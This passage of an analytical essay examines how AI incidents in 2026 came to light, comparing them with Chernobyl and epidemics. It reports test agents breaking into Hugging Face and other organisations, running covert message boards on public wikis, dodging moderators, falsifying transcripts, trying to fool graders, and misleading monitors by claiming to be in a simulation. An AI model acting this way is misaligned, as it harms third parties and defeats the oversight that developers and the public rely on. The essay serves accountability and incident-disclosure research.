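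Some organisations disclose their own incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported an "unsanctioned incident" in its cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). Many more incidents seem to go undisclosed. Parekh quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, a problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The Observatory's July count was 306. The two figures measure different things, and most of the companies' incidents may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell which ones are.

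This also limits any public warning scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes levels from 0 to 5. Level 3 means a consistent pattern of several incidents in deployed systems, and level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Observatory's reports would arguably justify level 3 already. If a developer discovered a level 4 case and kept it secret, everyone else using the scale would stay at level 3.

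### Comparison with radiation and disease

The Swedes could tell from the isotopes that the fallout came from a reactor, and doctors can identify a new virus by its genome. An AI emergency has no such unique signature. The commands in a server's records could have come from a person, any of several models, or a person using a model. Agents may have recognisable habits, such as a preference for certain web addresses or misplaced emojis in routine system messages, but these are weaker evidence of the source than an isotope ratio.

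Identifying the model would not show who was running it or whether it was following orders. In the matplotlib case, the agent's owner later published its instructions, which had not told it to attack anyone, so the strongest evidence that the agent had acted on its own came from the person responsible for it. A report may also be staged. One of Bollinger's interviewees mentioned a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts.

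Evidence of an AI emergency is easier to destroy than evidence of a nuclear accident or an epidemic. The Soviet government could not remove iodine from Swedish rainwater, and China could not recall infected travellers from Bangkok. A company can delete its logs in seconds, or let them expire under a routine policy that nobody would question. Radioactive traces fade too, but at a known rate that laboratories can correct for. However, anyone with access to digital records can copy them perfectly and send them abroad, as happened with the Wuhan health commission's notices in 2019.

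Unlike fallout or a virus, an AI system may also react to being watched by concealing what it has done, possibly even from its developer. In a test by researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, an agent publishing a phone app needed a telephone number and invented one instead of asking its operators, who found out only when they later read the logs. If a more capable system concealed something serious, the developer could honestly deny that anything had happened. Other machines' records are better evidence than the system's own account, and finding no traces becomes less reassuring as the systems improve.

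Lastly, an AI emergency may never leave the developer's building. Chernobyl's fallout landed in countries that had their own instruments, but a model that deceives its developer's researchers may harm nobody else until the company releases it. If there is a 5% chance that a leak or any other trace gets out, the risk of exposure cannot exceed 5%, however good the outside watchers are. A company that considered only its own losses would then report the event only if it expected to lose less than a twentieth as much from reporting as from exposure. If the model breaks into another company's systems, it almost certainly leaves a trace there, and the developer's best hope of avoiding exposure is that the victim blames an ordinary hacker.

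## The Hugging Face intrusion and the reviews that followed

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. By 5 August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed similar incidents. In most cases, the organisation responsible had found the incident in its own records.

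### What Hugging Face saw

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through a given flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private collections of source code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

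Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the break-in from several related security alerts, which it uses a language model to sort. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. They then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The commercial models they tried first blocked this work because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

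In a post on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model powered the agents or who was responsible. Hugging Face recognized the attackers as AI agents, perhaps because it works with AI every day and because thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments don't look like the work of a human intruder.

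The attack was probably already shrinking when Hugging Face's countermeasures ended it, so the company may not deserve all the credit. The best outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks. It found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' test runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Some agents were still copying source code early on 13 July.

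### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other on an internal software server and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

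Late on 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the following day, and by that evening they had a new message board.

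Different people at OpenAI therefore knew that agents were exchanging messages, that some had reached the internet and that a server had been compromised. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand what the messages meant. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It says it has since installed monitoring that reads the models' written reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

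### How the two companies made the connection

On Friday 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's own report is the better source for the date. The attack had come from OpenAI, but the company first thought it might be a victim, unlike the managers at Forsmark, who had at first wrongly suspected their own plant.

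At 12.03 GMT on Sunday 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Agents in new test runs were taking over more of the company's machines. Nothing about the alert suggested a link with Hugging Face. By 17.37 responders had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs. While investigating, they found an account at an outside company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where agents had been storing files since 9 July.

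On Monday 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials, strings of characters that work like passwords, among those files. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack on its own systems.

A match like this suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because two intruders can obtain the same password, and OpenAI's agents had found some of their passwords on public websites. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same account at Organization 1. An unrelated attacker was very unlikely to have left both. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face the same day and made it public on Tuesday 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post.

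The Swedes had traced the Chernobyl fallout without Moscow's help, but tracing this intrusion drew on records from both sides. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server, but an internal server name may mean little to outsiders. Hugging Face might eventually have worked out the source itself, or asked Organization 1 for records of who had used the account, but OpenAI's call settled the question within a day.

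OpenAI also knew much less than the Soviet government, which had evacuated a town before it announced anything. By OpenAI's account, nobody there knew until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company announced it a day later. For the nine days before it found out, OpenAI could not weigh staying silent against disclosing the attack. It could have learned of the attack from an outside report, but such a report could not yet have pressured it to disclose what it knew.

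### Doubts about OpenAI's account

OpenAI plausibly didn't know about the intrusion, but it was partly aware of the events that led up to it. On 6 August, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI researchers, the models had used a message board before the breach without the company's knowledge. But OpenAI's later technical report shows that an internal team had seen the messages in May and incident responders had seen them in June. The two accounts are consistent only if "the company" means its senior staff.

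The disclosure may also have been incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that, by OpenAI's count, the models had broken into four accounts at four unnamed outside services. OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly. Researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

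Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement counters a charge of deliberate attack, but not the complaint that OpenAI kept testing after three warnings.

The METR and Redwood investigation leaves some questions open. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and from about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent wrote and did. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and the other investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic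 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or the way OpenAI had conducted its inquiry. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The dates on which OpenAI learned of the intrusion therefore depend on its own account. Hugging Face took part in the calls of 17 and 20 July and could contradict OpenAI about those, but only OpenAI knows what its staff understood in June.

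OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. To their credit, they also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their findings.

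The transcripts used as evidence were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Some agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found small-scale falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read different logs. The falsifications were easy to spot and seem to have been experiments, but they mean that investigators have to consider whether an agent has altered the evidence, a problem that laboratories measuring radioactive fallout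 have not faced.

### Whether OpenAI would have found the intrusion by itself

Hugging Face's post probably did not lead OpenAI to the intrusion. The alert of 19 July came from activity on OpenAI's own machines, and the investigation that followed found the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI would have had to warn Hugging Face about those credentials in any case. If Hugging Face had detected the attack but not disclosed it, the two companies could still have talked on the same Monday and found the same matches. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the warning would have given it a reason to search its logs. At most, the post helped OpenAI's staff see the connection a little sooner.

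This reasoning depends heavily on the alert, which came six days after the intrusion, when agents in later runs happened to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports no alert while its agents were inside Hugging Face, and the three earlier warnings had not made it stop the tests for more than two days. Without the new activity on 19 July, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when someone at Hugging Face worked out whose server name was in the logs.

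It is less certain whether OpenAI would have told the public. It evidently did not announce every internal failure as it happened, since the message board became news only in August. But by 20 July it had little choice. Hugging Face had published its account and gone to law enforcement, and the press was covering the attack, including Axios in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that day. OpenAI could not explain the matching credentials without identifying itself, and Hugging Face had good reason to want the culprit known. In terms of the earlier model of a government's choice, OpenAI's probability of exposure was close to one.

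If Hugging Face had never noticed the attack, OpenAI would have had more freedom over what to disclose and when. It would still have needed to tell Hugging Face, which might then have had to warn its own users. Some public notice would probably have followed, though perhaps later and with fewer details. Hugging Face's detection therefore probably contributed more to the attack's disclosure than to its discovery.

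### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began searching its records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which Anthropic says prompted the search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day and had identified three intrusions by the second, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and on 30 July it published its findings.

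The models had been playing capture the flag, an exercise in which they must break into a computer to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

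Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed and ran it during the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The model captured the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at PyPI knew it came from an AI test before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not noticed at the time either. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

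The July search also missed an intrusion. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate. The overlooked runs included a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had found the mistake before METR examined anything, because it needed to give an outsider complete records.

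Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts only after it had found the four incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes a large undiscovered intrusion in those records much less likely. The Next Web mistakenly reported that the wider search had been needed to find the four incidents, when its purpose was to check for more.

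Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post had left out. Anthropic had admitted the incidents within a week of finding them, but took another six weeks to publish facts that changed how serious the incidents looked.

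METR got broader terms for its investigation than it had at OpenAI. The eight-week agreement could be extended, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers this access to its internal systems in October for safety reviews. METR had meanwhile searched its own tests, and by 31 August an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties (METR, 2026).

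### Meta and the AI Security Institute

A leak made Meta's incident public. On 5 August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company during a test and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident later that day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also built the tests in Anthropic's cases. According to CTV News, Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

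It is unclear who first noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had told Irregular about the open connection on 27 July, and Irregular had started its own investigation. Irregular or Meta may well have found the case by checking old tests for the same fault, in which case the discovery resulted indirectly from OpenAI's announcement, through Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Meta would have disclosed the intrusion without the leak, since it may already have been preparing a statement.

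Two days later the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account of the incident, including when it detected the activity and when it told the affected organisations. The senator also asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and wanted answers by 7 September. Blunt Rochester acknowledged that Meta had shared preliminary findings, but the questions suggest that these left out much of what an outsider would need to judge Meta's response.

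AISI detected its own incident on 28 July, apparently independently of these reviews. According to its *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs within an hour. Unlike Anthropic and Meta, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

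In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Both recognised that something was wrong, but nothing in AISI's account indicates that either knew the agent was part of a British government test.

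AISI found the activity up to three days after it began. It acknowledged that it had noticed through general security monitoring and had nothing in place to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the alert might have come much later. AISI told GitHub, where the agent had been active, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted. It then published its account on 4 August.

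### Victims who noticed nothing

| Case | Who first noticed | What outsiders noticed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | The attack, but not its source | Hugging Face's post, then OpenAI's admission |
| Three Anthropic cases, the earliest from April | Anthropic, searching its records | Nothing at the two organisations it reached; PyPI removed the package automatically | Anthropic's post in July |
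| Anthropic's January case | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | Unclear | Anthropic's post in September |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | A leak, then Meta's confirmation |
| AISI's tests, July | AISI's security team | A maintainer and a member of the public distrusted the code | AISI's post |

Hugging Face is the only victim in these cases known to have discovered a break-in and announced it. It had good monitoring, and it faced hundreds of agents at once. In each of Anthropic's cases, agents worked alone and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. An organisation with weak passwords probably doesn't watch its logs closely either. If so, models are most likely to break into organisations that won't notice.

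Nobody can calculate from these cases how often victims notice intrusions, because the list leaves out those that neither side has found and those that victims found but blamed on ordinary criminals. The cases show that a trace on somebody else's computer is of little use unless the computer's owner is looking. Even the people at PyPI and on GitHub who noticed something could have stopped the immediate harm without learning who was responsible.

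Hugging Face's detection nevertheless helped bring other cases to light. It helped make OpenAI's admission quick and unavoidable, and that admission prompted the search in which Anthropic found three more intrusions. The January case followed from the same effort, and Meta's probably did too. Although an outsider's discovery gave other developers a reason to search, outsiders could not have done the searching for them, because the evidence for Anthropic's four cases came from its own transcripts and AISI caught its agents on its own network.

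Intrusions can also be hard to detect, even when a company looks for them. Anthropic's new monitoring software missed the Mythos 5 intrusion when run on the transcript, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the software treated this claim as true. As The Next Web pointed out, legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims would have had anything to report if Anthropic had not gone back through its old tests.

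## Volunteers who found AI agents' traces on public websites

Anthropic found its intrusions in its own transcripts, but public websites recorded some of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. On 4 September four researchers published about 18,000 messages that AI agents had written between May and July, mostly on an obscure German wiki. Within a week OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents were its own, and by then many other people were searching the web for more traces.

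### A message board on a dormant wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the records of DSEWiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers. They had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were doing timed research exercises, usually with five questions each. In one example, they had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a long break, and later as little as 65 seconds for a question.

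OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the web but not to write to it. But some old wikis let visitors change a page with a type of request that normally only reads one. The agents used this to pool their answers, so an agent with only a minute to reply could look up what others had already worked out.

The agents first managed to write on DSEWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Activity jumped on 16 June, and over the next week the agents made some 13,000 edits, about 650 times as many as people had made in ten years. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ, which would survive longer. Agents also shared ways around the limits on their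 internet access, tried to exploit flaws in the wiki and posed as its moderators. The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

The moderator was the first outsider known to have seen the trace, three months before anybody published it. Spam was a sensible explanation because old wikis attract a lot of it. Melting snow was a similarly sensible explanation for the Finnish officers in 1986. Deleting the pages could have destroyed the evidence, but the wiki keeps old versions of any edit longer than 64 characters.

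The agents signed with 3,700 different names, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

### How the researchers found it

News of the Hugging Face intrusion made the researchers wonder whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. They considered which kinds of website an agent restricted to reading might still be able to write to, asked a language model, Kimi K3, for suggestions, and checked the candidates. The Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found the messages in late August.

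The four volunteers had relevant experience. Sydney Von Arx, for example, runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd is a former trader who now does AI research. But they had no special access, and the records they used had been public all summer. They found the traces about two months after the agents had left, too late to stop them.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The messages appeared faster than any person could post them and dealt with narrow factual questions of the kind AI companies use in training and tests. About half of the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki's public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also recorded visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, beginning on 21 June.

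The names are weak evidence, because anyone can sign as OpenAI and a model may be wrong about which company made it. The link to Azure is also weak evidence, because Azure has many other customers. The timing of the visits is much stronger evidence. Curious employees might have visited the wiki in September after reading the news, but 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited on 26 June alone, when nobody had publicly connected it with AI agents. By far the most likely explanation for such interest in a nearly inactive German programmers' site is that OpenAI's staff had traced their own agents to it.

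The researchers were lucky to have this evidence, because most websites don't publish their visitors' addresses. If they had known only the names and the cloud provider, they could still have asked OpenAI awkward questions, but they would have had little sign that the company already knew the answers.

They also inferred that OpenAI had intervened, since the agents stopped a day after the first visits, but the exercise might have ended on schedule. The moderator's deletions are a poor explanation. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, found that similar activity on an unrelated site collapsed on the same day.

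OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, but the researchers still could not establish what the agents had been trying to do. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI did not release. They also could not tell whether the exercise was part of training or testing.

### An attack that took four months to trace

The wiki helped explain an attack that outsiders had noticed in May but not understood. On 11 and 12 May, somebody submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. Within hours, a member of the RubyGems security team announced a "major malicious attack", and RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days. Security companies examined the packages but could not see their purpose, because the packages collected information that was already public on British local government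 websites.

On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They credited another searcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded the packages. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. An AI-text detector rated the samples it was given as entirely AI-written, but could not identify whose AI had written them.

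In a second post, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), Willison was more convinced by the packages' similarity to the wiki agents. Both fetched the same kinds of files with similar tricks, and OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The dates strengthen this argument. A hoaxer could have put "oai" in a package name, but could not have copied habits from DSEWiki on 11 May, because the agents first wrote there on 24 May.

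Some packages also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed only in July. Kitts and the others could not tell from the packages whether the attempts had worked.

They reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison saw two possibilities and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first is quite believable, because Anthropic overlooked a whole set of test runs while deliberately searching for intrusions.

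### More sites, and counts that differ

The search spread quickly after the researchers published their data. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six people or groups had findings for Reuters to review by 9 September. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group had 23 that it considered credible. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, had found messages on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of sites above ten.

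A Discord group called Swarmchasers had its own list of at least 14 websites with suspected traces of AI agents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites had not been traced to any company.

Some of the sites were very small. Fortune (2026) described a high school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents had made close to 30 edits, and text-sharing sites where they had exchanged more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics. At Vanderbilt University, agents had requested one campus news link tens of thousands of times. These requests put their queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, in a public log. Such keys are easy to get, and the presence of one in the log is not evidence of a break-in at the FBI.

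The agreement on "more than ten" offers limited reassurance because the groups did not work independently. Many searched for strings of text, usernames or obscure questions that had already turned up on the German wiki. Suppose, for example, that 15 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 on the other list. If the two searches had been independent, the longer list would contain about five-sixths of all the sites, and the total would be about 28. But searchers who follow the same clues tend to find and miss the same sites, so the true total could be far higher. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

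### Attempted break-ins and the Australian announcement

Reuters pointed out that leaving messages on wikis is closer to spam than to hacking. The findings became more serious later in September. Cable and colleagues examined the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. Agents had used it to reach pages they could not open themselves. The researchers released about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

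On three occasions, agents that had failed to get data by ordinary means tried to break into the website that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June. None of the agents' tasks had anything to do with hacking. The attempts were small, and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded, though they could not see private scans or other routes the agents might have taken.

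The volunteers tied the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the agents OpenAI had already acknowledged, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not make that link for New Mexico. A separate record gives the Australian link good support. On 21 June, an agent had posted a request on DSEWiki for the agency's prescription statistics and for technical details that would help retrieve them.

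Old scans also helped date the behaviour. On 6 March, two months before the activity on RubyGems and the wikis, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the page directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and then put a small program into a web address. The evidence for similar agents in November 2025 is weaker. The most recent activity dated from 16 September, after OpenAI had confirmed the wiki case, so either OpenAI's fixes were incomplete or somebody else's agents were doing the same thing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month.

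On the day Transluce published its findings, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement covered more websites than Transluce had reported, so the government evidently had its own information. The shared date doesn't show that Transluce's report prompted the announcement. Australia also disclosed that an agent had gained access to non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). The public scans had shown only failed attempts, so the public traces understated what had happened.

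The Australian news prompted a further search. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public data on behalf of Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, and reported the results in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They found that agents had got into staging environments, which are test versions of websites not meant for public use. Agents had also probed the sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, among others.

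Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric counted 55 targeted websites between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected was public, so these were not necessarily break-ins. Smalley also mentions reports that agents had hacked the US Department of Education. Asymmetric sells such investigations and so benefits from the attention, but it was careful about what it could not establish. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Only OpenAI or the owners of the websites might have the missing records.

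### The dispute over OpenAI's silence

The visits indicate that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki on 21 June, 75 days before the researchers published and nearly three weeks before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. It's less clear how far up the company the knowledge went. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the internal investigation.

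OpenAI said that claims its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison reasonably called this denial quite narrow. It covers the lawyers but not resistance from other staff, and it refers to "the incident" while Reuters' sources described a wider inquiry, so both accounts could be literally true. Reuters' sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge their motives or how much they saw.

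The company also said that it had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. It said the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face intrusion and would not have belonged in a report on it. The researchers agree that two separate groups of agents were probably involved. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki is an important missing piece, because it shows that agents with a harmless task can also build message boards. Willison suggested that training might have taught successive agents where to find the wiki. If training also encouraged agents to build message boards, the wiki would be relevant to explaining the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has the records that could settle whether training had these effects.

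The outside review by Wijk and colleagues was unlikely to find the wiki, because nearly all its activity ended on 22 June, four days before the period OpenAI let them examine. That period matches the Hugging Face attack and its immediate build-up, so OpenAI may have chosen it for that reason, not to hide anything.

OpenAI's reply to Congress may be harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, the reply, dated 31 August, left out the wiki, although one question in the congressional letter was "rather clearly" about such events. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up. It was one only if the people who approved the reply knew about the wiki and understood that the question covered it. If Reuters' sources are right about "weeks", some officials probably knew by then. But a large company can also give an incomplete answer because the people drafting it never asked an engineer who knew about the omitted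 events.

Willison doubted a cover-up for a different reason. He thought it made no sense to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. That is true in hindsight, but in July OpenAI could reasonably have thought discovery unlikely. The one outsider known to have noticed the messages had taken them for spam, and hardly anyone visited the wiki. Admitting to them had also become more damaging, because after Hugging Face a second case would have suggested a pattern. A company weighing only its own losses might well have kept quiet. Or OpenAI's staff may have thought of the messages as a nuisance and never considered announcing them.

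Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This seems too confident. OpenAI's staff let the tests go on despite several internal warnings. Public pressure in June might have made them more careful, but the Hugging Face agents got out by a different route, and fixing the wiki problem would not have closed it.

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch. DSEWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. OpenAI could have sent either of them a private message in June with almost no effort and without a public announcement. Within days of finding its own models' intrusions, Anthropic notified the organisations they had attacked.

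The wiki case is still the clearest example among the AI incidents of outside detection leading to an admission. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion soon after learning of it, but it had very probably known about the wiki for more than ten weeks and said nothing until outsiders published the messages. It might have disclosed them later anyway, but nothing it has said suggests it had planned a date.

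The admission was also limited. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept quiet. It said a broader review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", which does not rule out lesser incidents. Two weeks later it acknowledged the intrusions in Australia.

On 9 September, OpenAI promised to "soon" share a framework for reporting "misalignment", its term for such behaviour, in training, evaluation and deployment. Axios reported that this would take some weeks. That scope would cover the agents' activity on the wiki whether they were being trained or tested. But if OpenAI alone decides which events are serious enough to report, it could leave out a case it regards as spam. For this reason, Mowshowitz argues that disclosure has to be mandatory.

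### How the searches compare with ProMED

Like ProMED, the searches depended on scattered people who noticed something odd and told others quickly. Within a week of the first wiki findings, Wiedermann-Möller's tip about RubyGems had led to a detailed public report on packages that security companies with paid analysts had failed to explain in May.

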